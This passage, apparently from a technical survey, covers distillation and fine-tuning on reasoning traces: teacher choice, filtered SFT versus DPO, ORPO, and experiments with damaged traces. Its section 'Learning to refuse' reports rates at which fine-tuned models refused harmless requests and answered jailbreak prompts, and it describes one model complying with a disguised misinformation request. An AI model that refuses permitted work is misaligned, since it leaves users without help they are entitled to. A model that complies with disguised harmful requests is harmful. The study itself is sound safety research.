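Longer training did not close the gap in the two models that Li and colleagues tested. The response length limit did not explain the gap either, since models trained on DeepSeek's traces still lagged when the limit was tripled to 96,000 tokens.

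### Branching as an explanation

Li and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two teachers explore a problem. They had a model label each step in the traces. In the DeepSeek traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new idea and 62.0% continued an existing line of reasoning, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% in the gpt-oss traces. A step that proposed an idea was followed by another such step 53% of the time for DeepSeek and 34% for gpt-oss. On the rolls problem, a trace that often changes ideas might start to count trays, switch to counting the rolls that left the bakery, then propose a third method before finishing either calculation.

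The student models learned from the traces to jump from one new idea to another. Qwen3-8B did this more often after training on DeepSeek traces than after training on gpt-oss traces, and it sometimes returned to an idea it had already abandoned.

To test whether branching causes the harm or is only correlated with it, Li and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the steps in every trace and trained the students again. Students trained on gpt-oss traces generally lost more accuracy, while those trained on DeepSeek traces lost little and improved on some tests, which suggests that many of DeepSeek's steps were unnecessary.

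They then filtered the DeepSeek traces by how much they branched, measured by how many steps contained words such as "Perhaps" or "Alternatively". Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4% after training on the full set, 59.6% with the half that branched least and 56.2% with the half that branched most. The largest average gain was 3.6 points, when Qwen2.5-7B was trained without the tenth of traces that branched most and tested with the longer response limit. Removing the longest fifth of traces lowered scores by 2.9 to 6.5 points, so the benefit did not come from shorter traces.

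These experiments are good evidence that excessive branching hurts, but branching does not account for the whole gap. For Qwen3-8B, the best filter recovered 2.2 points of the 5.3-point gap between the two teachers. The filtering results do not include Llama-3.1-8B, which had by far the largest gap, at 21 points.

### Mismatch between teacher and student

A more general explanation is that a correct trace can still be unsuitable for a particular student. It may skip steps the student needs or use patterns the student rarely writes. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing this directly by giving the student part of a correct trace and measuring how often it can finish the problem from there. If a student given the rolls trace up to "48 − 36 = 12" still cannot reach 7, the rest of the trace is probably too far from what it can do.

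Yang and colleagues measure fit without generating any text. At each token of a trace, they record the student's surprisal, −log p, which is the token's SFT loss before training. They also record the token's rank, which is 1 if the student considered it the most likely token, 2 for the next, and so on. Their rank-surprisal ratio for a whole trace is:

`RSR = Σ min(rank, 100) / Σ surprisal`

A lower ratio is better. A token that the student ranks second with a probability of 0.1 has, on its own, a ratio of 2 / 2.3 = 0.9. A token ranked first with a probability of 0.9 has a ratio of 9.5, because the student has little left to learn from it. A token ranked 60th with a probability of 0.001 has a ratio of 8.7, because it is foreign to the student. The measure therefore favours traces that the student would not write by default but that are still fairly natural for it.

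Across the 11 teachers, the ratio's correlation with the students' later scores averaged 0.86 in absolute value, compared with 0.49 for surprisal alone. The evidence comes only from mathematical traces, and the correlation falls to about 0.70 if the limit on the rank is lowered from 100 to 50 or removed.

Several experiments support the idea of a mismatch between teacher and student. *TraceForge* (2026) compared a strong teacher's traces with traces in the style of the student's own model family, using the same questions and answers. The family-style traces gave scores 3.7 and 7.1 points higher. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studied training on the student's own responses instead of SFT, and found that the best teacher depended on the student's size. For a student with 0.6 billion parameters, it measured more useful guidance from a copy of the student that had seen a correct solution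 than from an outside model. For a student with 1.7 billion parameters, an outside teacher did best on a set of yes-or-no questions.

*Hint Tuning* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to shorten the traces of models that already reason. A reasoning model writes a trace for each of 1,000 problems. The researchers then find the shortest opening part of each trace that lets an instruction-tuned model solve the problem, and they train the reasoning model on that part and the answer. If no part is enough, they keep the whole trace. They tried this with the model's own traces and with traces from DeepSeek-R1. They tested the results on only two contests of 30 problems each, so the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

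| Version of the model | AIME 2025, problems solved | HMMT 2025, problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22 | 12 |
| Hint Tuning, own traces | 15 | 16 |
| Hint Tuning, DeepSeek-R1 traces | 13 | 8 |
| Ordinary SFT on external traces | 14 | 15 |

The model trained on its own traces solved two more problems than the one trained on DeepSeek's in one contest and eight more in the other. But ordinary SFT on external traces came within one problem of the model trained on its own traces in both contests, so external traces may have worked badly only with this particular method of shortening. All three trained versions did much worse than the original model on AIME.

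In some cases, a student clearly learns more from a teacher outside its own model family. Llama-3.1-8B learned more from several Qwen teachers than from Nemotron-Super, a model from the Llama-Nemotron family. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, gpt-oss was the better teacher for both Qwen and Llama students, although its text was harder for them to predict.

That last result contradicts Yang and colleagues, who found that DeepSeek-R1 was a better teacher than gpt-oss-120b for all five of their students. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were students in both studies. The amount of data is one possible reason for the disagreement. A student may struggle to pick up an unfamiliar style from 5,000 problems but manage it with 500,000, and then benefit from the more direct reasoning. This is a guess, because neither study varied the amount of data on its own. The studies also used different tests,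 and only Li and colleagues restricted training to correct traces.

Different students largely learn best from the same teachers, which is evidence against mismatch as the main cause. In Yang and colleagues' results, QwQ-32B is among the three best teachers for every student, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus is always the worst. When they used their ratio to choose among six teachers, they got the same one for all five students. The main exception is DeepSeek-R1, which ranks near the top for Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B but only sixth or seventh for the three smaller Qwen models. Mismatch is probably real, especially for small students, but some traces seem to be better training material for almost every student. Whether the teacher and student belong to the same model family is a poor guide to both mismatch and the quality of the traces.

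A compromise is to start from the student's own reasoning and correct it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a method that uses supplied evidence to repair the student's trace, then applies ordinary SFT to the repaired trace and a verified answer. This keeps much of the student's style and, unlike STaR without rationalisation, can use failed attempts.

### When the provider shows only a summary

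All 11 teachers in the study by Yang and colleagues have publicly available weights, so anyone can run them and read their full traces. Some commercial providers hide the trace or show only a summary. A developer can still collect prompts and outputs from these providers' models, but not the full text that the teacher used to reach its answer.

In one record in *DeepSeek-R1*, the problem is to find the one whole number that makes a certain minimum sum an integer. In the trace, the model tries a geometric picture, switches to calculus, questions a result that "seems too simplified", checks its steps and then arrives at 12. The output summarizes this as a short, clean derivation, without the questioning or checks. SFT on the output alone would teach the student to present a solution, but would give it few examples of how to find one or catch a mistake.

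Leaving out DeepSeek's less useful branches might do no harm, but deleting a tenth of the steps from the more direct gpt-oss traces noticeably hurt the student models. A summary usually removes far more than a tenth.

Developers can instead have another model write the missing reasoning. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes Trace Inversion, which trains a model on visible traces and then uses it to write traces for the questions and answers of a teacher whose own traces are hidden, optionally with the help of summaries. Each resulting record combines the teacher's answer with another model's account of how to reach it. This resembles rationalisation and has the same weakness, because the model is given the answer before it writes the trace.

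In *TraceForge*, family-style traces did better than the teacher's own, which suggests that rebuilt traces need not be worse for training. But a rebuilt trace cannot show how the hidden model reasoned. If only the hidden model can solve a problem, the rebuilt trace may assert the difficult step without justifying it. Providers' terms can also restrict this use of their models' answers. *TraceForge* uses text from Qwen3.8-Max for training because that model's terms allow it, and offers a version of its method for teams that see a legal risk in using answers from Claude or OpenAI models.

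## How preferences decide which records are used

"Preference data" can mean preference pairs, selected responses, or records whose output is a verdict on two responses. The question about the baker's rolls could appear in all three.

| Dataset | Prompt | What follows the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | The question about the rolls | Better response: "… 48 − 36 = 12. She gives away 5 of those, so 12 − 5 = 7. She still has 7 rolls." Worse response: "… 48 − 36 = 12. She still has 12 rolls." |
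| Selected responses | The question about the rolls | One trace and output, ending in "She still has 7 rolls." |
| Verdicts | The question, the two responses above labelled A and B, and a request to choose the better one | Trace: "Both find that 12 rolls are left after the sale. B stops there and ignores the 5 she gives away." Output: "A" |

A selected response and its prompt form an ordinary SFT record. A verdict can be the output of an SFT record too, with the two responses included in the prompt. The loss mask excludes the prompt, so the student learns to compare the responses rather than write them. Developers use verdict records to train judging models. They can add a copy of each record with the two responses swapped and the verdict changed to match, so that the model can't do well by favouring whichever response comes first.

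Pairs can also train a reward model, which acts as a judge by giving each response a score r. In the standard method that Lambert describes, the probability that a person prefers the first response to the second is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Training minimises −log σ(r₁ − r₂) over pairs in which people preferred the first response. Scores of 0.7 and 0.2 give a probability of 62%, and so do scores of 10.7 and 10.2, because only the difference matters. A response with a high score is therefore probably better than others, but it may not be good.

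Either kind of judge can then select responses for SFT.

### Training on accepted responses

Suppose that a model answers prompt x with response y, meaning a trace and an output together, with probability π(y | x). The acceptance rate a is the total probability of the responses that the selector would accept:

`a = Σ π(y | x), summed over acceptable y`

Discarding the rejected responses leaves samples from the model's own distribution, conditioned on acceptance:

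`π⁺(y | x) = π(y | x) / a for acceptable y, and 0 for all others`

If the model solves the rolls problem by one method 30% of the time and by another 20% of the time, a is 0.5, and the two methods make up 60% and 40% of the accepted responses, which is still a ratio of 3 to 2. A pass-or-fail selector gives the student no information about which accepted response is better, so lucky guesses that pass stay as common relative to sound reasoning as they were before selection.

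SFT on these samples raises the average of log π(y | x). Let ∇ stand for the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises a quantity fastest. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, the average gradient over accepted responses is:

`Σ π⁺ ∇ log π = (1/a) Σ π ∇ log π = (1/a) Σ ∇π = ∇a / a = ∇ log a`

Filtered SFT raises log a, where a is the acceptance rate. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* and compare it with the policy gradient, the basic RL update. With a reward of 1 for accepted responses and 0 for the rest, the policy gradient is ∇a, which equals a × ∇ log a. On a single prompt, the two updates therefore point in the same direction and differ only in size.

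This holds only while the samples come from the current model. If a teacher wrote them, the student moves towards the teacher's accepted responses instead. Song, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) that the update is then generally no longer the one RL would make. Even the student's own samples go out of date as it trains on them. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) credits Qin and Springenberg with showing that ordinary SFT optimises a loose lower bound on the RL objective. The bound follows from the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u, where u is a response's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The two sides are equal at u = 1, but at u = 5 the right side is only about 2.6, so a long run of SFT on a stored dataset may drift from what RL would do.

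### Easy and hard prompts

The extra factor of a matters when a dataset has many prompts. A policy gradient gives ten times as much weight to a prompt the model solves half the time as to one it solves 5% of the time. Whether filtered SFT does the same depends on how the developer handles prompts with several accepted responses.

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, show that the difference is whether the summed gradients of the accepted attempts are divided by the number of attempts at a prompt, N, or the number accepted, K. Dividing by N gives an estimate of the policy gradient. Dividing by K gives an estimate that approaches ∇ log a as N grows, but doesn't reach it at any finite N because a prompt with no accepted attempts contributes nothing. Song and colleagues give the prompt's expected weight as 1 − (1 − a)^N.

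| Use of the accepted responses | Weight when a = 50% | Weight when a = 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all of them | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |
| Average them within each prompt, 4 attempts | 0.94 | 0.19 | 5.1 |
| Average them within each prompt, 64 attempts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Keep sampling until one passes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

Keeping one accepted response per prompt, chosen at random, has the same expected effect as averaging over all the accepted responses to that prompt. Keeping every correct response gives easy prompts more weight, as the policy gradient does, even if the method is called SFT.

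Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain acceptance rate. A model that could learn to answer every question correctly would reach the same result with either, but the choice seems to matter for real models, which often can't learn to do that. When Tajwar and colleagues trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes, their method improved more slowly at first than two standard RL methods but overtook them after about 30 passes. It also did better when the model could make many attempts at each problem. This is only indirect evidence about filtered SFT, because their method also lowers the probability of rejected responses.

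### Best-of-n

The simplest way to select responses with a reward model is best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n responses. Unlike an answer check, best-of-n keeps a response even when all n are bad.

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far selection moves the data from the original model. It is the average, over the selected responses, of the natural logarithm of each response's probability after selection divided by its probability before. If a filter accepts a fraction a of responses and discards the rest, the divergence is log(1/a), which is 0.69 at an acceptance rate of 50% and 3.0 at 5%.

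Many papers gave the KL divergence for best-of-n as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this is only an upper bound and showed that a best-of-n response beats a single ordinary sample at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

| n | Upper bound on the shift | Shift with an answer check, a = 50% | Upper bound on the win rate |
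|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 80% |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 91% |

A shift of 0.64 means selected responses are typically about 1.9 times as likely as before, and 1.40 means about 4.1 times. The answer-check column follows from Beirami and colleagues' example of two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. Once almost every selection is correct, further sampling changes nothing, so the shift cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69.

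When a reward model gives every response its own score, sampling more responses can always turn up a slightly higher one. Long traces almost never repeat word for word, so the true shift from picking the best of n responses stays close to the bound, which reaches 2.4 at n = 30. A larger n therefore gives the reward model's mistakes more influence over the dataset. The bound covers only the selected responses, and how far SFT moves the student also depends on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

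### Four attempts at one problem

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the rolls problem and the selector accepts the two that end in 7. The last three columns show how strongly each method's first update pushes each response's log-probability up or down.

| Attempt | Reasoning | Output | Filtered SFT | Policy gradient, 0/1 reward | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 − 36 = 12, then 12 − 5 = 7 | 7 | +1/2 | +1/4 | +β/4 |
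| B | 36 + 5 = 41 rolls are gone, and 48 − 41 = 7 | 7 | +1/2 | +1/4 | +β/4 |
| C | 48 − 36 = 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | −β/4 |
| D | 48 − 5 = 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 | −β/4 |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has four pairs to train on here: A over C, A over D, B over C and B over D. Its loss for one pair is:

`L = −log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )`

The better response is y_w and the worse one is y_l. The reference model π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before DPO, and β sets the scale. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If β is 0.2 and training raises the log-probability of A by 2 and lowers that of C by 3, the gap between them grows by 5, the expression in brackets becomes 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss would be just as low if the log-probability of A had fallen by 1 and that of C by 6. DPO can therefore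 lower its loss while making the correct response less likely, which SFT on that response would not do.

SFT discards C and D, so its dataset would be the same if A and B had been the only two attempts. DPO uses the wrong answers, but it can't use a prompt on which every attempt succeeded, whereas SFT can. DPO's pairs also don't record whether the better response was right or only less wrong than the other, and they usually leave out how much better it was. Meta included the strength of each preference in the loss for Llama 2's reward model, but Lambert reports that Meta dropped this for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk.

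Neither dataset marks where a rejected trace went wrong, but DPO can sometimes isolate the error when the two traces in a pair begin the same way. A and C are identical through "48 − 36 = 12". Identical tokens after identical text have identical probabilities, so they cancel in the loss, which then depends only on what follows, where C stops too early. B and C share no such opening, so training on that pair also lowers the probability of C's correct subtraction.

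### Is SFT on accepted responses enough?

Filtered SFT is simpler than DPO and needs no pairs or reference model. The argument that it is also sufficient depends on four premises.

Selecting records by preference depends partly on the selector accepting the right responses. A check of the final answer can pass bad reasoning, and Anthropic has had a case in which filtering with a preference model failed. Preference-oriented SFT (PoFT), described in *Preference-Oriented Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Fan, Hong and colleagues, 2025), is meant to correct for uneven data during training. Its loss favours a student model that gives each target response a higher probability than already instruction-tuned models do. The "preference" is for one model over another, so each prompt still needs only one response. The instruction-tuned models' probabilities also serve as a measure of each record's quality.

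Fan, Hong and colleagues report consistent gains over SFT with several datasets and base models, and further gains when they added data filtering or DPO. PoFT therefore seems to supplement selection rather than replace it. Its measure of quality is debatable for reasoning traces because it rates familiar text more highly. The gpt-oss traces in the previous section were harder for students to predict than DeepSeek's, yet produced better students in the larger comparison, so PoFT could undervalue records like those.

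The argument also assumes that someone can produce acceptable responses to the prompts that matter. At an acceptance rate of 5%, four attempts all fail 81% of the time, so most of the hardest prompts are left out of the dataset. This is a good reason to sample more or find a better teacher, but not to switch to DPO, because DPO also needs an acceptable response.

SFT on good responses can make some bad ones more likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so some other responses must become less likely, but these may not include the mistake a developer cares about. Suppose good response A and bad response C share an opening, but C then stops too early. If the model writes that opening 20% of the time and stops too early in 30% of those cases, it makes mistake C 6% of the time. If SFT on A raises the probability of the opening to 50% but only lowers the chance of then stopping too early to 20%, mistake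 C becomes more common, at 10%. Enough training on accepted responses should eliminate the mistake, but real training often stops well before that point.

Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2025), in *PORT*, cite the paper that introduced odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) for evidence that SFT can leave undesired text with a high probability. ORPO adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

`L = L_SFT − λ log σ( log [odds(y_w) / odds(y_l)] ), where odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))`

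P is the response's average probability per token, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The SFT term raises the probability of the better response, while the penalty widens the gap between the probabilities of the better and worse responses. ORPO needs no reference model or separate SFT stage.

Finally, rejected responses would have to add little to the accepted ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence for this in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. They sampled four responses to each mathematics problem, trained on them, and repeated the process with new samples. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests.

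| Method | Uses rejected responses? | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Filtered SFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| Filtered SFT with a correction for outdated samples | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeated DPO | Yes | 48.8% | – |
| Policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1 | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO is a widely used RL method that scores each response against the others for the same prompt. The corrected version of filtered SFT scored within a point of GRPO on both models. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's advantage over the plain policy gradient to skipping prompts on which every attempt failed, because training on those prompts did harm. They suggest that a wrong final answer may be too coarse a reason to make a whole response less likely. For example, making all of C less likely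 would also penalize its correct subtraction.

Rejected responses can also destabilise training, because their log-probability can fall without limit and the objective of a plain policy gradient on stored data keeps improving as it does. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing them gives an objective with an upper limit, since the log-probability of an accepted response can't rise above 0. DPO limits the problem because the gradient from each pair shrinks as the gap between the accepted and rejected responses grows.

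Filtered SFT improved faster than GRPO at first, but GRPO then overtook it. The SFT model's responses quickly became less varied, which left it with fewer new solutions to learn from. This loss of variety matters most when a model writes its own training data over many rounds, and less for one round of SFT on a teacher's records.

### Pairs with artificial mistakes

*PORT* (preference optimisation on reasoning traces) is evidence that rejected responses can help. Lahlou and colleagues split the written solutions to GSM8K's 7,473 training problems into 34,197 steps. Each prompt contained the question and the steps so far, and the preferred response was the correct next step. To make the rejected response, they replaced every digit in that step with a random one. For example, "48 − 36 = 12" might become "70 − 95 = 31".

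Lahlou and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon2-11B on the correct steps, then applied DPO to the pairs. Of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems, the original model solved 721, the SFT model 731 and the DPO model 777. On AQuA, a harder set of 254 algebra questions, they solved 80, 78 and 89. Lahlou and colleagues attribute the small drop after SFT to overfitting, but a difference of two questions is far too small to show that. The gain from DPO on GSM8K is more convincing. DPO also did better than SFT with Mistral-7B, at 42.7% against 39.1%.

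The DPO model had an extra stage of training, and no version had the same amount of additional SFT, so there is some doubt about how much of the gain came from the wrong steps. But the choice of wrong steps clearly mattered. When a small model, Gemma-2B, wrote them and the researchers then scrambled the digits, accuracy fell to 53.7%, below that of the original model. With the better-performing scrambled pairs, ORPO reached 55.4%, the same as SFT, while DPO reached 58.9%.

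This seems to conflict with the results of Xiong and colleagues, where DPO did worse than filtered SFT. The form of the pairs may explain the difference. In *PORT*, both responses follow the same earlier steps and differ only in their digits, so nearly all of the training signal concerns the arithmetic. Xiong and colleagues compared complete responses, which can differ in many ways unrelated to the error. The two studies also used different models and data, and neither tested this explanation.

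### Learning to refuse

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, September 2026) compares plain SFT, SFT with reasoning traces, and ORPO on refusing harmful requests. GPT-4o wrote the traces, which explain why a request is safe or harmful. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer in two tests, and the percentage of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused. Lower is better throughout.

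| Model and test | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WildJailbreak | 55.5 | 47.8 | 45.3 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, StrongREJECT | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmless requests | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, WildJailbreak | 59.1 | 44.2 | 38.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, StrongREJECT | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, harmless requests | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
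| Qwen3-8B, WildJailbreak | 51.2 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrongREJECT | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, harmless requests | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

ORPO did better than plain SFT in all nine rows. It also reduced harmful answers the most in the measurements, though only narrowly for Qwen on StrongREJECT. An appendix to the paper instead states that SFT with reasoning produced the largest reduction.

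ORPO and SFT were trained on different data, so ORPO's lead doesn't prove that rejected responses made the difference. Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 from a safety dataset, BeaverTails. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so Nguyen and colleagues built a set of 11,179 prompts for it from BeaverTails. That set had more than twice as many safety prompts and no ordinary ones, which could account for much of the drop in harmful answers. It doesn't as easily explain why ORPO also refused fewer harmless requests than SFT.

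The two kinds of SFT can be compared more directly because they used the same prompts. Adding reasoning greatly reduced harmful answers to StrongREJECT for Llama and Gemma. It made little difference on WildJailbreak, whose prompts disguise the request more elaborately. In one example, the Llama model classified a disguised request for misinformation as safe in its reasoning, then complied. Reasoning also reduced refusals of harmless requests in all three models, and almost eliminated them in Gemma. However, Llama scored lower on 200 general-knowledge questions after SFT with reasoning (31.5%) than after plain SFT (35.5%), and lower still after ORPO (28.5%).

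Nguyen and colleagues also identified the direction in the models' internal activity that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In all three models, the directions after SFT and after ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after SFT with reasoning. Switching from SFT to ORPO therefore changed the direction less than adding reasoning traces did, even though ORPO used different training data as well as rejected responses.

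## Correctness and form of the reasoning

People use "quality" for three merits of a reasoning record. Its output can be correct. The steps in its trace can be valid, meaning that each is true and follows from what came before. The trace can also have a useful form, in which the model checks results, abandons a failing approach (backtracking) or questions its own plan (reflection). A record can have one of these merits without the others, as three attempts at the rolls problem show.

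| Trace | Output | Correct output? | Valid steps? | Useful form? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trays make 48 rolls and three hold 36. 48 − 36 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7. Check: 36 + 5 + 7 = 48. | 7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four trays make 46 rolls and three hold 34. 46 − 34 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7. | 7 | Yes | No, two errors cancel out | No |
| Four trays make 48 rolls and three hold 36. 48 − 36 = 12. Wait, she also gave away 5. 12 − 5 = 8. | 8 | No | All but the last | Yes |

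An answer check keeps the trace whose errors cancel and discards the one that accounts for the missing rolls but gets the last subtraction wrong. Whether that is the right choice depends on what a student model learns from each trace and how people will use the traces it writes.

### Damaging the content or the structure

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of correctness and form by damaging traces in different ways. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 undamaged mathematics and coding traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from 5 to 17, and its score on a coding test rose from 48.9% to 57.0%. Newer models have long surpassed these scores, which are useful here only for comparing datasets.

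The damage tests used a smaller dataset of 4,618 mathematics traces with correct answers, written by QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba. To change the content, Li and colleagues replaced digits with random ones or removed passages with words such as "wait". In another version, they instead used the same number of traces that ended in wrong answers. To change the structure, they had a model divide each trace into steps, starting a new one at each point of backtracking, self-checking or change of approach. They then shuffled steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. In these structural versions, they did not change the output, which contained a full worked solution.

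The table gives the student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests. The untrained student averaged 54.2%. The paper reports 56.7%, which does not match its four scores.

| Training data | Average accuracy, by share of the traces changed |
|---|---|
| Undamaged traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| Random digits | 20% changed: 64.5%; 50%: 64.2%; 70%: 62.0%; all: 2.7% |
| "Wait" and similar words removed | 20% removed: 62.3%; 50%: 65.9%; all: 63.0% |
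| Steps shuffled | 33% shuffled: 62.3%; 67%: 57.2%; all: 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 33% deleted: 62.3%; 67%: 53.5%; all: 49.5% |
| Steps replaced from other problems | 33% replaced: 63.7%; 67%: 52.0%; all: 44.5% |

Training only on wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, about a quarter of the 12-point gain from the undamaged traces. Most of the loss came from AIME, where the student solved 9 problems instead of 12. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance. For example, removing 20% of the reasoning words lowered the score by 3.6 points more than removing 50% did, which makes no sense as a real effect.

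Shuffling keeps every step, so it isolates the effect of order. A shuffled version of the rolls trace might open with "Check: 36 + 5 + 7 = 48", before any step has calculated the 7. Students trained on fully shuffled traces still wrote long responses full of reasoning words. More than 92% of their responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", when there was nothing yet to reconsider, so they had learned the phrases that go with checking without learning when to check.

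To test whether a clean solution is enough to train on, every step of the trace was deleted, leaving only the worked solution in the output. The student trained on this scored below the untrained model. Training on short written solutions from a public dataset also lowered the model's scores on all four tests. These results support the concern about providers that show only a summary of the trace. However, deletion also shortens the training text and the student's later responses, so the lower scores could come from the loss of length, the loss of checking and backtracking, or both. Replacing steps mostly avoids this problem because the traces stay about as long, and it did even more harm than deletion.

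The experiments by Li and colleagues show that a student can tolerate many local errors in its training traces if the argument is still coherent. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Changing a third of the steps lowered performance about as much as many of the changes to content, and randomising every digit almost destroyed the model's performance. Shuffling also changes more than form, since a step that uses a result not yet derived is no longer valid reasoning. The experiments do not show that more backtracking is better, and the later finding that heavy branching makes DeepSeek's traces worse for training suggests otherwise.

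### Why a wrong answer can still teach

A trace of several thousand tokens can be sound until a late mistake makes the output wrong. SFT trains the student on the whole trace, so it learns from many valid steps as well as the mistake. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that adding such traces gave better results on unfamiliar kinds of problem than training on correct traces alone. The paper attributes the improvement to the valid steps, to a slower fall in training loss, which reduced overfitting, and to more varied token choices (entropy rose by 35.67%), which led the trained model to explore more when solving a problem.

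*Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written traces with wrong answers could be better training data than correct solutions written by people, because the model's text was closer to what the student model would write. Paraphrasing the human solutions to sound more like a model also improved results. Since the traces differed in both writer and correctness, the comparison shows that the benefit of a familiar style can outweigh the harm of a wrong answer, but not that wrong answers are harmless. The OpenThoughts project also found no clear benefit from verifying answers.

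Valid steps do not guarantee a correct output. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) describes small models fine-tuned on correct traces and solutions. On one set of questions, MARCO, more than 93% of samples from two of the models had a correct trace followed by a wrong answer. On another, bAbI, the figure was about 5%, so the problem depends heavily on the task. Algorithm-generated traces, which a program could verify, led to the lowest accuracy of all the kinds tested. Traces from DeepSeek-R1 led to the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B.

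A developer therefore can't assume that the most rigorous trace is the most useful. The reason may again be a mismatch between the traces and the student, but this is a guess.

### Ten damaged examples

If a student needs only the form of reasoning, very few records should be enough. In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with strong mathematical training, on sets of ten examples, with 20 passes over each set. The instruction-tuned version of the same model generated the examples. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

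| Ten training examples | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.8% |
| Steps and correct answers | 64.0% |
| Steps and wrong answers | 62.6% |
| Steps in shuffled order | 52.4% |
| Steps with garbled characters | 51.6% |
| Steps with mismatched solutions | 46.7% |
| Answers only | 8.3% |

Ten examples can hardly teach much mathematics, so most of the gain must come from abilities the model already had. The choice of examples mattered little. On one test, five random sets of ten averaged 81.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Training on answers alone gave very poor results, presumably because the model learned to skip the working.

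Yang and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to imitation of a step-by-step format. That fits the wrong-answer result, where the score fell by only 1.4 points. It fits the other damaged sets less well, since they lost between 11.7 and 17.3 of the 26 points that good examples had gained. If the format alone were enough, shuffled steps should have worked about as well as ordered ones. The student therefore benefited from seeing steps that built on one another, even at this tiny scale.

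The result probably depends on the student too. Yang and colleagues found that weaker models could not generalise from so few examples, while stronger ones had less to gain. In the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) contrast this study with work in which SFT expanded the set of problems that a model could solve at all. Bringing out an existing skill with ten records does not show that 500,000 records can do no more than that.

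### Right answers with invalid steps

Ordinary language makes it hard to measure how often a correct answer follows invalid reasoning. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, avoided this difficulty with iGSM, a generator of artificial word problems that records which quantities each answer depends on. They trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on valid traces only. A program then checked each step in the models' own traces for correct arithmetic and use of the right quantities.

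On problems that needed up to 15 operations, the maximum in training, correct answers and valid traces nearly always went together. On test problems that needed 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no arithmetic or formatting errors and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity. For example, if a manatee has 21 salivary glands and a salt marsh has 21 manatees, a step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands still gets the right total, and a reader who checks only the arithmetic will miss the error.

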